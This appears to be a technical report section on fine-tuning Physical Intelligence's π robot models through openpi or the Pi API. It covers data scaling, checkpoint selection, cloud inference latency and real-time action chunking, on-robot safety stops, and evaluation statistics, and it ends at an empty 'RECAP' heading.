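A developer using openpi first converts the recordings to LeRobot, an open file format for robot data, and then writes a short program that puts the robot's numbers in the order the model expects. PI's *Normalization statistics* gives that order for π0. The first six numbers are the left arm's joint angles, and the seventh is its gripper position. The next seven are the same values for the right arm, and a mobile robot adds two for the speed of its base. Angles are in radians, and a gripper value of 0 means fully open and 1 fully closed. If the robot uses the opposite convention and the developer forgets to convert the values, the gripper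 will open when it should grasp.

The models have slots for more numbers than most robots need, and the code fills the unused ones with zeros. In *pi05-piper1h-ea*, one user's recipe for π0.5, the robot's format uses 14 of the model's 32 slots, and seven of those 14 are also always zero. This padding makes it easy to fit in a smaller robot, but openpi's slot order has no obvious place for a wheel loader's throttle and bucket. PI doesn't explain how it connected the wheel loader to its model.

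The control rate also matters because it determines how long a chunk of actions lasts. PI ran its UR5e and Franka arms at 20 steps a second and its lighter arms at 50, so a chunk of 50 actions lasts 2.5 seconds on the UR5e and Franka arms and one second on the lighter ones.

### Scaling the values

A joint angle might range over two radians while a gripper ranges from 0 to 1, so openpi rescales every quantity to a similar range before training. One method, which the π0.5 recipe uses, relies on two values from the recordings: q01, which 1 percent of the values fall below, and q99, which 99 percent fall below. It replaces each value x with

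y = 2(x − q01) / (q99 − q01) − 1

This puts most values between −1 and 1. For an elbow with q01 = −0.5 and q99 = 1.5, an angle of 1.0 becomes 0.5. When the robot runs, the software reverses the calculation to turn the model's output back into angles.

The method can produce extreme values for a joint that rarely moves. If q01 is −0.001 and q99 is 0.001, a rare movement to 0.1 is normalized to 100, and a few such values can destabilize training. Physical Intelligence lists this among openpi's known problems and suggests adjusting the limits by hand.

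Developers whose type of robot appeared in PI's own training can also reuse PI's limits, so that the same movement keeps the same scaled value. *Normalization statistics* recommends trying both PI's limits and new ones. One Hugging Face user tried both for *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task* ("bussing" means clearing a table). New limits seemed likely to help, because the user's operators had moved the arm at about a fifth of the speed of DROID's operators. But the two versions predicted movements almost equally well, and the one with PI's limits was slightly better. This result comes from a single task, but it suggests that choosing between reasonable limits matters less than avoiding extreme ones.

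### Training and choosing a checkpoint

Training then works much as it did for the original model. Developers can change all of the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones. Physical Intelligence says full fine-tuning needs more than 70 GB of graphics memory, which requires a data-centre processor such as an H100, while LoRA needs more than 22.5 GB, which a high-end consumer card can provide. The instructions for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, list over 100 GB for full fine-tuning and over 46 GB for LoRA, so developers who buy hardware that only meets PI's minimum may have to use fewer examples per training step. Running a finished model takes about 8 GB.

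*Imagining Recovery* (2026) describes a typical full run. The team recorded 100 demonstrations each of picking, placing and pushing, and fine-tuned all of π0.5 on one H200 processor. The recordings contained absolute joint positions, which the software converted into changes from the current position. The tuned model ran on consumer graphics cards. It produced ten actions at a time, and the robot carried out eight before receiving the next ten.

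A training run saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals, and the last one isn't always the best. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 45 demonstrations of a new task in simulation. With more training, the model got steadily worse at other tasks and eventually at the new one too, even in scenes like those in the demonstrations. It had probably memorised the demonstrations so closely that it couldn't recover from small mistakes.

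The developer therefore has to try several checkpoints on the robot. Twenty attempts with each of five checkpoints, at 45 seconds per attempt, take 75 minutes, plus the time to reset the scene. Twenty attempts per checkpoint are also too few to tell an 80 percent success rate from a 90 percent one.

### openpi compared with the managed service

The table sets the two side by side. "Not published" means that PI's public description of the API leaves the point open.

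| Step | openpi | Pi API |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | π0, π0-FAST or π0.5 | PI's latest, version not named |
| Recordings | Developer records and converts to LeRobot | Developer records and uploads; format not published |
| Action order and scaling | Developer writes the conversion and picks the limits | Not published |
| Training computer | Developer's own or rented | PI's |
| Full fine-tuning or LoRA | Developer decides | Not published |
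| Choice of checkpoint | Developer tests and decides | Not published |
| Running the model | On the robot or a server the developer chooses | PI's hosted gateway |
| Mixing in PI's original training data | Public datasets only | Possible for PI; not published |

The service saves its users the work of finding processors, but how much more it saves them depends on the unpublished rows. A developer still has to know which gripper values mean open and which mean closed, even if PI's software does the conversion. Because the settings are hidden, an API user whose robot moves oddly after training may have to ask PI about the scaling limits, which an openpi user can check directly.

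### What 200 demonstrations can teach

Suppose a company records 200 demonstrations of folding a t-shirt, each 45 seconds long, at 50 time steps a second. That makes 2.5 hours of data, or 450,000 time steps. With three cameras, the set contains 1.35 million images. If the operator needs a minute between attempts to lay out the next shirt, the whole session takes nearly six hours.

Almost every time step can start a training example, in which the model learns to imitate the chunk of the next 50 commands. The π0.5 recipe uses 64 examples per training step, so one pass through the dataset takes about 7,000 training steps. The 20,000 training steps in openpi's worked example would cover the dataset almost three times.

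But 450,000 overstates the variety in the data. Neighbouring time steps are 20 milliseconds apart and look nearly the same, so the data contains only about 200 separate attempts at grasping the first sleeve. These are enough for the model to learn the company's preferred fold, the order of the steps and where to put the finished shirt. The model also learns the operators' pace, so if they fold slowly, the robot probably will too.

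Rare problems are much harder to cover. A problem that affects one shirt in a hundred will appear twice on average in 200 demonstrations, and has a 13 percent chance of not appearing at all. If the laundry wants 99 good folds out of 100, either the model has to handle many such problems using what it learned before fine-tuning, or the company has to record them on purpose.

The model also can't learn from the set how to handle changes in anything the company kept fixed. If every shirt was white and every recording came from the same table, the model can't learn from the 200 demonstrations which features of the scene matter to the task. Yadav and colleagues tested this with a real arm. They recorded about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and about 100 of putting plates in a rack, keeping each task in one place with small changes of position, and then tried unfamiliar backgrounds, objects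 and camera angles. In their simulated tests, models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did much worse in altered scenes than in scenes like those in the recordings, even though the original model had learned from 117 tasks. Choosing the training length and learning rate more carefully did not close the gap.

This may not matter much for a fixed workstation in a factory. But a company that plans to install the robot at ten laundries would do better to record 20 demonstrations at each than 200 at one.

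### Which recordings to keep

*Imagining Recovery* discarded attempts that failed a quality check and cut the parts where the arm was waiting. Many of the commands in those parts amount to "stay still", and a model that imitates them may stop at the same point and never restart, because the camera image no longer changes. PI evidently had this problem too, since it added a better filter for idle stretches of DROID data to openpi in September 2025.

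Removing failures meant that the model in *Imagining Recovery* never saw a collision or a displaced object during fine-tuning. The team wanted this because it was testing a separate method for recovering from such events, but it would be a drawback for a business. PI was able to keep clumsy recordings in π0.7's original training data by labelling their speed, quality and mistakes. PI does not say whether API customers can label their recordings this way. If they can't, it is probably best to start with clean demonstrations and add examples of recovery after seeing how the robot fails.

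The service from Dexmal, the Chinese rival, includes a guide to recording data, according to Li. A company that has never trained a robot may benefit more from that guide than from a somewhat better model.

### How much data is enough

Yadav and colleagues note that people often fine-tune with fewer than 100 demonstrations or a few hours of data. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) used 20 demonstrations for each task, such as pressing a red button or putting a marker in a mug.

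Harder tasks take longer to record, and the results can still be unreliable. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes fine-tuning a model based on π0.6 for household challenges proposed by an outside roboticist, Benjie Holson. They included turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Most used under nine hours of data each, and the sock used about eight. The robots averaged a 52 percent success rate and 72 percent task progress, measured by steps completed or in other ways. The company said it had not tried to maximize the success rate, but a customer with a similarly difficult task should expect a first model that fails often.

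The same post reports that PI also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had not gone through π0.6's robot training. It never completed a task and averaged 9 percent progress. So a few hours of recordings are enough only because the model has already learned from thousands of hours on other robots.

### Does PI's newest model need less data?

PI says its newest model needs less data but gives no figure, and the best public measurements are of its older models. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six models on varying numbers of demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. They tested each checkpoint in 400 attempts. The demonstration counts in the table are totals across ten tasks, so 50 means about five per task.

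| Tasks | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different layouts | 63.0% with 50 demonstrations | 75.0% with 25 |
| Different objects | 44.5% with 50 | 61.5% with 15 |
| Different goals | 42.8% with 50 | 47.5% with 15 |
| Long tasks | 49.8% with 100 | 63.5% with 25 |

Overall, π0.5 needed between a half and a fifth as many demonstrations as π0. The two models share a basic architecture and differ mainly in their original training, so better training can evidently cut the data a customer needs. When fine-tuned on all of the roughly 430 demonstrations for the first group of tasks, both models succeeded about 97 percent of the time, so a company that can record plenty of data for an easy task would gain less from a more data-efficient model.

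This makes PI's claim plausible, but a newer model isn't always better in this respect. Chand and Villa Floran also tested NVIDIA's GR00T models. With 25 demonstrations of the tasks with different layouts, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for N1.6 and 27.5 percent for N1.7. NVIDIA had reported that each new version was better than the last without fine-tuning. π0.7's success with shirts on an unfamiliar arm is therefore only weak evidence that it also learns quickly from a customer's data.

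In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (PI) published results from two partners, Weave and Ultra, in which fine-tuned π0.6 models outperformed fine-tuned π0.5 models. These tests did not vary the amount of data, so they don't show how it affects performance either. One result suggests that the same recordings can be more useful if they are also included in the model's original training. When PI did this with Weave's data for π0.6, repeated missed grasps fell by 42 percent and the number of times a person had to step in fell by half.

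An API customer could test the claim by fine-tuning π0.5 with openpi on the same recordings and comparing the two models on the same robot. A robotics researcher told the Chinese outlet AIX财经, in the article that 钛媒体 republished, that he wants to run a similar test with his own model. To measure data efficiency, the customer would have to train both models on 50, 100 and all 200 demonstrations and see how many each needs to reach the same success rate.

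### What a model can lose

Fine-tuning on one task can damage abilities the model had before. *Actions as Language* (2025) attributes this to robot recordings being narrower than the images and text that the vision-language model first learned from. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case. After the vision-language model Qwen3-VL was trained on robot data alone, its score on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87 percent to 0.04 percent. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the score is weak evidence of how well it could still recognize objects.

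A laundry needs its robot to recognise a striped shirt after training on white ones, but not to answer questions about pictures. The losses that Yadav and colleagues measured on other tasks and altered scenes are therefore more relevant to it than any decline in answering such questions.

One remedy is to mix the customer's recordings with some of the original training data, but the results conflict. *TwinBrainVLA* reports that an equal mix of robot data and general questions about images did not prevent the damage, whereas Driess and colleagues found that adding web data helped robots follow instructions. The tests measured different abilities, which may explain much of the difference. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, the evidence on whether web knowledge survives robot training is thin, and the clearest controlled result comes from PI's knowledge insulation.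 *Actions as Language* notes that even where mixing works, finding the right proportion takes many training runs and robot tests. PI could do this work once for all its customers, and it has the private recordings that openpi users lack.

Freezing the vision-language part failed when Driess and colleagues tried it, and it also makes the π models much harder to fine-tune. When Chand and Villa Floran froze it during fine-tuning, π0.5's success rate on long tasks fell from 98 to 47 percent. The success rates of the recent GR00T models fell by at most 6 points with the same change, probably because NVIDIA had also kept that part mostly frozen during the original training.

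Yadav and colleagues, who include PI co-founder Sergey Levine, found a simpler method. They take the weights before fine-tuning, θ_pre, and after it, θ_ft, and average them:

θ = (1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft

With α = 0.5, every weight ends up halfway between its old and new values. On real robots in unfamiliar scenes, the averaged models had a success rate about 40 percent higher than models trained with the best earlier fine-tuning methods, and they kept more of their ability at other tasks. Averaging adds no training time, but someone has to choose α by testing on the robot. An openpi user can average the weights today because both sets are on their own computer. An API customer who can't download the weights would need PI to offer averaging.

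The problem returns whenever a customer adds a task. If a laundry teaches its robot to fold towels in June, the robot could fold shirts less well than it did in March. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that when the new training included a few of the old demonstrations, GR00T N1.5 forgot much less than a small model trained from scratch, and sometimes forgot nothing. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found more forgetting with recordings from real robots than earlier work had reported in simulation. It also found that the choice of scaling affected how well replaying old data worked.

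The laundry should therefore keep its shirt recordings and include at least some of them when it trains on towels. It could also retrain PI's original model on both sets of recordings, which takes longer but avoids building on a model already narrowed by training on shirts. PI does not say which model the API starts from in a customer's second training run.

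## Controlling a robot from a model in the cloud

After fine-tuning, the customer's model stays on PI's computers and the robot reaches it over the internet. Engineers call this hosted inference. Its main drawback is latency, the time between sending an observation and receiving the actions computed from it, because the robot and the objects around it may keep moving meanwhile.

### The path of one request

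On the shirt-folding robot with two arms and three cameras, a program on the robot's own computer gathers the model's inputs and shrinks the images to the size the model expects (448 by 448 pixels for π0.7). Uncompressed, three such images take up 1.8 megabytes. Uploading them would take about 180 milliseconds at 80 megabits a second, the speed Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) assume for a 5G mobile connection in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*. Compressing the images to a tenth of that size would cut the upload to 18 milliseconds. The robots in *ReferTrack* (2026), which follow a moving target, send their images as JPEG files.

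The server then computes an action chunk, which is only about 3 kilobytes, so the reply travels quickly. The program on the robot puts the 50 actions in a queue and passes one to the motor controller every 20 milliseconds. According to Ai and colleagues, PI's robots use a simple controller that pushes each joint harder the further it is from its target and damps fast movements.

If the robot sends images faster than the server can process them, requests can pile up and the robot will receive commands based on old images. *ReferTrack*'s server avoids this by keeping only the newest waiting image.

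The type of connection also affects delay. Most internet services use TCP, which delivers data in order, so one lost packet holds up everything behind it. Modal (2026), a cloud company that rents processors to PI, helped PI build a channel on a different protocol, UDP, to avoid these stalls. The robot connects once, then sends images and receives actions over the same channel. In an advertisement, Modal says this added 10 to 15 milliseconds for PI's own test robots, with processors in a nearby region. PI gives no latency figures for API customers.

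The network is often a small part of the total delay. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports a delay of 109 milliseconds for a fixed robot wired to a server in the same building. The model took 97 milliseconds of that and the network took 7. A mobile robot needed 139 milliseconds, partly because its small on-board computer took 11 milliseconds to resize the images.

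### Pauses and jerks

The simplest approach is for the robot to carry out part of a chunk, stop, and wait for the next one. PI used this approach in its published tests of π0 and π0.5, according to its 2025 paper *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models*. If the robot waits 100 milliseconds after every half-second of movement, it stands still for a sixth of the time. If it waits 300 milliseconds, that rises to more than a third.

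Waiting also makes the robot less accurate. The demonstrations contain no such pauses, so pausing leads to situations that were not in the training data. For example, a piece of cloth that was swinging when the arm stopped hangs differently when the arm starts again. A robot that is catching something or keeping its balance can't wait at all.

The robot could instead request the next chunk early and keep moving while it waits. But the new chunk may not fit the movement in progress. The model generates each chunk from fresh random noise, so the current chunk might move the gripper toward the left sleeve and the next one toward the right. The robot would then have to change direction suddenly when it switches chunks.

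A common fix, temporal ensembling, averages the old and new chunks, which smooths the change but sends the gripper to the middle of the shirt.

### Real-time chunking

PI's solution, published in June 2025, is real-time chunking (RTC). It borrows from inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. In RTC, the model treats the movement the robot will have made by the time the reply arrives as fixed, and generates the rest to fit.

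Let H be the number of actions in a chunk, d the expected delay counted in actions, and s the number of actions between one request and the next. The first d actions of the new chunk cover the time when the robot is still following the old one, so RTC holds them at the old values. The last s actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the model generates them freely. For the actions in between, the old chunk contains a plan that the robot has not yet carried out. RTC pulls the new chunk towards that plan, but less and less strongly, so the model can still correct itself. Counting actions from 0, the strength of the pull on action i is

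w = 1, if i < d

w = c(eᶜ − 1) / (e − 1), if d ≤ i < H − s, where c = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

w = 0, if i ≥ H − s

RTC applies this pull at each step of flow matching, the process that turns noise into a chunk. The computer first estimates where the unfinished chunk x is heading:

â = x + (1 − τ) · v(x, τ, o, C)

It compares this estimate with the remaining actions of the old chunk, y, and multiplies each difference by its weight. It then traces the result back through the network, much as in training, to find how x should change:

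g = w(y − â) · ∂â/∂x

Finally, it adds this correction to the ordinary step:

x ← x + δ · (v + k · g), where k = min(5, (τ² + (1 − τ)²) / (τ(1 − τ)))

Over PI's five steps, k is 5, 4.25, 2.17, 2.17 and 4.25. The limit of 5 is needed because the fraction is infinite at the first step, where τ = 0. When Black and colleagues set the limit much higher, the chunks became jerky.

RTC works with an existing model without retraining, but its correction raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The software also needs an estimate of the delay in advance, so it stores the last ten delays and uses the longest.

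### A worked example

A chunk of 50 actions lasts one second at 50 actions a second. Suppose the robot requests the next chunk after 15 actions and the reply takes 200 milliseconds. The robot carries out another 10 actions in that time, so RTC holds the first 10 actions of the new chunk fixed.

| Actions in the new chunk | Same moments in the old chunk | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 16–25 | 1 |
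| 11–35 | 26–50 | Falls from 0.90 to almost 0 |
| 36–50 | None | 0 |

The weight falls quickly, to 0.19 by action 23, halfway through the overlap. When the reply arrives, the robot skips the 10 fixed actions, which it has already performed, and continues from action 11. It sends the next request five actions later, so it receives a new chunk every 0.3 seconds.

If the reply is lost, the robot still has 25 actions of the old chunk left after the planned switch, or half a second of movement, in which to try again. A second request sent at the planned switch, with the same delay, would bring a new chunk with 15 actions to spare. If that request also failed, a third would bring one with five to spare. However, the last actions in the old chunk are based on images a full second old.

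Requesting chunks later leaves less time for this. In π0.7's other setting, the robot executes 25 actions between requests. With the same 200-millisecond delay, only 15 actions, or 0.3 seconds, would remain after the planned switch.

### Tests with added delay

Black and colleagues first tested RTC on 12 simulated tasks with movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. Each chunk had eight actions, and the delay ranged from zero to four actions. RTC handled delay better than the alternatives, including a method that generates 64 candidate chunks and picks one that fits. Temporal ensembling did badly even without delay.

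The researchers then used π0.5 to control real two-armed robots in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, folding laundry and making a bed. They added 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds to the normal delay and made ten attempts at each task in each setting they tested. In total, the robots ran for 28 hours over 480 attempts.

The robot using RTC completed tasks just as quickly with 200 milliseconds of added delay as with none, while the robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower. RTC's lead was statistically significant at 100 and 200 milliseconds. The robot using RTC finished steps sooner even after the team subtracted the pauses from the other robot's time, so it also made fewer mistakes. The difference in final score was large on the candle task, where the robot had only one try. With temporal ensembling, the arms shook so much at either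 added delay that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

This is strong evidence that a robot can do careful work with objects that mostly stay still despite a steady delay of about 300 milliseconds. But PI added fixed delays to a good wired connection, while a customer's connection may also drop out for seconds at a time.

### Moving the work into training

In December 2025, PI published a version that removes the extra computing time. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, teach the model to continue from actions that are already fixed. For each training example, the computer picks a random delay d and leaves the first d recorded actions free of noise. It mixes noise only into the later ones:

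x = a, with τ = 1, if i < d

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε, if i ≥ d

Setting τ to 1 marks these actions as finished for the network. Training minimises the usual flow-matching error only for the actions from d onwards. When the robot runs, the computer supplies the fixed actions and the model generates the rest, without backpropagation through the network.

In the simulated tasks, this version did better than the original at delays of two or more actions and very slightly worse at delays of zero or one. The team also tested both versions on making espresso and building cardboard boxes, with π0.6 running on a remote H100 processor. The two versions succeeded about equally often and worked at about the same speed, but the average latency was 108 milliseconds with the newer version, compared with 135 for the original.

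The new version has two drawbacks. It fixes only the actions the robot will certainly have performed and ignores the rest of the old plan. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) proposes a way to restore the gradual pull during training. Developers also have to choose in advance which delays to train for. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 with delays of up to 12 actions, which is 240 milliseconds at 50 actions a second. On the slower UR5e arms, the same 12 actions cover 600 milliseconds. A customer with a fast robot and a slow connection could exceed the limit, and PI does not say what the API does then.

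### When the connection fails

Physical Intelligence lists "network connectivity challenges for some" among the areas for improvement in the early API deployments. It doesn't say how many robots had trouble, how long the interruptions lasted or what the robots did during them.

A robot that loses its connection should use the remaining actions in its queue while it tries to reconnect, slow down before they run out, and then hold still. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which software on the robot compares its actual movement with what the cloud model predicted. If they differ too much, the robot stops and holds its position.

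The developer has to choose a safe state for each machine and task. Holding still is a good default for an arm over a table, as long as the gripper doesn't let go, but not for a robot that is pouring hot coffee. A wheel loader has to brake and perhaps lower its bucket.

If a chunk arrives 800 milliseconds after the robot sent the images, its first 40 actions were meant for moments that have already passed. After a long interruption, the robot should discard late replies and start again from new images.

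Some functions have to stay on the robot because they must work when both the network and the model fail. These include limits on speed and force, collision detection, and an emergency stop that does not depend on the model's software. They are needed even when the connection is good, because the model can still send a dangerous movement. In PI's own tests, for example, the robot's protective stop ended the runs in which the arms shook. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot that can use either a local or a remote model, with the action queue and whole-body control kept on the robot in both cases.

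### Which tasks tolerate the delay

RTC hides latency but does not remove it. In the worked example, the robot always acts on images 0.2 to 0.5 seconds old. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) notes that a robot can still fail even with an uninterrupted supply of actions.

How much this matters depends on the task. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026), Bansal, He and colleagues used π0.5 on one remote graphics processor to control ten real robot arms. Some arms sorted stationary toy bricks, and others picked moving bricks off a turntable. The processor couldn't serve all the arms on time, so some ran out of actions and had to wait.

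In one test, one turntable arm shared the processor with nine arms sorting still bricks. When the processor served the arms in turn, the turntable arm had no action to perform 43 percent of the time and picked up 2 bricks a minute. When the team gave it priority, it had no action 13 percent of the time and picked up 8.3 bricks a minute. Waiting for actions slowed the arms with still bricks much less. In another test, the time they spent without an action rose from 8 to 46 percent, but their rate fell only from 9.4 to 6.5 bricks a minute. Each result comes from three one-minute runs, but the difference is large.

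The arms in this experiment slowed each other down even though the network was fast. API customers could have the same problem if PI serves many robots from each processor, which would be cheaper for PI.

Tasks such as folding laundry, packing still objects and clearing a table therefore suit remote control, because an object that nobody touches will be in the same place half a second later. Tasks that need precision can also work, as the match and the network cable show. Sudden, unpredictable movement is much harder to handle. An item on a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres in half a second. A model can anticipate that movement if the speed is constant, but not if a worker knocks the item sideways.

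Policies that do not use chunks are far more sensitive to delay. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model chose one action at a time, ten times a second. It worked smoothly when computing an action took 5 milliseconds, but became jittery and much less successful when the team raised this to 60 milliseconds.

A mobile robot's reception also varies as it moves around a building. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) suggests that the robot should choose the location from which it sends a request, so that it has a connection both then and when the reply is due.

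### In the cloud, on site or on the robot

A developer can avoid the internet by running the model on a server in the same building or on a computer inside the robot. Research laboratories often use a nearby server. openpi recommends one for the DROID robot because the laptop that controls the arm lacks a powerful graphics processor. Trossen Robotics' *Async Inference*, a guide from a manufacturer of robot arms, gives settings for running π0.5 this way. Its example blends overlapping chunks with a weighted average. A closely related method made PI's arms shake at long delays, so these settings may cause the same problem with a distant server.

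The best recent measurements for computers on the robot come from *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 open models on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a processor for robots. The table compares its results for π0.5 with those from larger processors.

| Place | Processor | Computing time per chunk | Network round trip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | Jetson Thor | 318 ms, or 44 ms after optimisation | None | Xu and colleagues |
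| On site | L40S | 73 ms; 211 ms for five robots together | 5–10 ms | Bansal and colleagues |
| Nearby data centre | H100 | 42 ms; 87 ms for five robots together | About 10–15 ms | Bansal and colleagues; Modal for the network |

The two teams used different software and inputs, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, a well-optimised robot computer can evidently run a model of π0.5's size about as fast as an H100 running PI's standard code, and it adds no network delay. However, the optimisation stores each of the model's weights in only 4 bits, which changes the actions somewhat, and Xu and colleagues did not test how this affects success on real tasks. They found software for this optimisation for only two of the 18 models. The processor also draws 40 to 130 watts. At 130 watts, an eight-hour shift would use about a kilowatt-hour of the robot's battery.

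Jiang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, reach a conclusion more favourable to servers. They calculate that π0 would need 53 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor but only 28 on a B100, a newer data-centre processor, including the delay from a 5G connection. Over a 4G connection to a distant data centre, the total would be 273 milliseconds, much slower than running the model on the robot. These are best-case calculations. The same method gives 6 milliseconds for π0 on an H100, whereas Bansal and colleagues measured 42 for the closely related π0.5.

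The stronger argument for the cloud is that it can run larger models. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a Jetson Thor could produce only about four chunks a second with a 9-billion-parameter model, while a B100 could produce 74. π0.7 is smaller, but its image generator needs four H100s, so no current robot computer could run the generator at a useful speed. PI wrote in 2025 that it did not want the size of its models to depend on what fits inside a mobile robot.

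A distant data centre may also be good enough for many jobs. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, robots remained productive with network delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds, and their performance fell steadily as the delay rose towards 500. Random variation around 50 milliseconds made little difference, because the queue of actions absorbed it. For a fixed arm in a factory, a server on site offers most of the same computing power and keeps working when the internet fails. However, someone has to buy and maintain it, and PI would have to let the customer install the model there.

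Some researchers divide the model between the robot and the cloud. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) puts a large language backbone on a server and keeps the parts that process images and produce actions beside the robot. With 400 extra milliseconds of delay, a real arm controlled by the divided model put a toy bear in a box in nine of ten attempts, even when the team moved the target. VLASH, an alternative to RTC that ran entirely on the server, succeeded in three of ten attempts with the moving target. At 1,000 milliseconds, the divided model succeeded seven times, compared with none for VLASH.

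Jiang and colleagues had found such divisions unattractive because the robot has to download a large amount of intermediate data before it can act, which would take 258 milliseconds over 5G. But they assumed that the robot waits for that data every time. A slow download does much less harm if the part of the model on the robot can keep reacting to new images while it uses older results from the server.

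## Testing on the robot and learning from failures

With the Pi API, the customer tests each fine-tuned model on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next, so careless testing can waste weeks of recording.

### An inside-out shirt

Physical Intelligence doesn't describe how it and its partners dealt with the inside-out garment, but a laundry could go about it as follows.

Suppose the laundry has fine-tuned a model on 200 demonstrations, all with shirts the right way out. The robot then folds an inside-out shirt neatly and adds it to the pile. More recordings of ordinary folding won't help, because the robot did what the existing ones taught it. The staff first need to see what the robot usually does with such shirts. If one shirt in a hundred arrives inside out, seeing 20 cases would take about 2,000 shirts, so the staff turn 20 shirts inside out themselves and film each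 attempt.

They then record an operator reaching in through the hem, pulling the sleeves through and folding the shirt. This could take a while, since PI needed about eight hours of recordings to teach a robot to turn a sock. The laundry trains the model on the old and new recordings together, so that the robot can still fold ordinary shirts and doesn't start turning them inside out.

The next test has to include both inside-out shirts and shirts that are right side out. If the robot now handles 12 of the 20 inside-out shirts but leaves one sleeve unturned on the other eight, the next recordings should start from a shirt with one sleeve unturned. The laundry could instead teach the robot to drop inside-out shirts in a separate basket, which is far easier to learn. At 500 shirts a day, a person would have about five to turn.

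### What to measure

The success rate, the obvious measure, depends on what counts as a success. In *π*0.6*, PI's standard laundry test required the robot to take a t-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it in a corner of the table within 200 seconds. A stricter test also required the collar to face up.

Success rate ignores speed, so PI also reports throughput, the number of successes per hour. A business should count human interventions per hour as well, because someone has to pay for them. In this made-up comparison, the version with the higher throughput may be the worse choice:

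| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Success rate | 95% | 85% |
| Successes per hour | 38 | 51 |
| Failures per hour | 2 | 9 |

If each failure takes a person two minutes to sort out, version B uses 18 minutes of that person's time every hour and version A uses four. PI's partners have reported similar measures. Weave counted interventions per load, and Ultra counted items packed per hour.

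Intervention counts vary a lot by chance. Four interventions in one hour are compatible with a long-run rate from 1.1 to 10.2 an hour. At the same pace, an eight-hour shift would have 32 interventions, and the range would narrow to between 2.7 and 5.6 an hour.

### How many attempts are enough

Robot tests are slow, so people often make only 20 attempts. Suppose the robot succeeds in 18 of them. A standard way to find which true success rates fit that result is the Wilson interval:

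[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.9), n is the number of attempts (20), and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The result is 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70 to 97 percent. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts could therefore have a true failure rate anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent.

Comparing two versions takes even more attempts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

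n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True success rates | Attempts with each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 80% and 90% | About 200 |
| 90% and 95% | About 430 |
| 98% and 99% | About 2,300 |

Early improvements are therefore easier to detect than late ones, although the late ones decide whether a robot can work alone. At 45 seconds per attempt and a minute to lay out the next shirt, comparing success rates of 90 and 95 percent would take one robot about 25 hours. Few customers will do that after every training run. They can save some time by starting both versions from the same positions and by timing each attempt, since a gain in speed often shows up sooner than a gain in success rate. Once the robot does paid work, every shirt can also count as an attempt.

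### More demonstrations or live corrections

The simplest response to a failure is to record more demonstrations, as the laundry did. But a skilled operator rarely gets into the situations that the robot does. As PI explains in its post on *π*0.6*, this matters because a robot that misplaces its gripper slightly ends up in a scene a little unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, and so on until it fails.

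Small risks add up over a long task. A 45-second fold takes 90 chunks at one every half second. If each chunk has a 0.2 percent chance of leading to a mistake the robot can't fix, the robot fails 16 percent of its folds. If it learns to recover from half of those mistakes, it fails 9 percent.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing data. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the method in 2011, and PI uses a version in which a person decides when to step in. An operator watches the robot run its current model, takes over when it makes a mistake and shows how to recover. The team adds the corrections to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. In the laundry, the operator would take over when the robot starts to fold a shirt with one sleeve still inside out. The staff wouldn't have to guess which situations to set up, because the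 robot's own mistakes would produce them.

Ultra's remote staff already make such corrections during paid work, and the company says they improve the next model. But the method takes up an operator's time. *π*0.6* also points out that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts correct inconsistently. Corrections work well for large mistakes but do little to make a robot faster.

### RECAP

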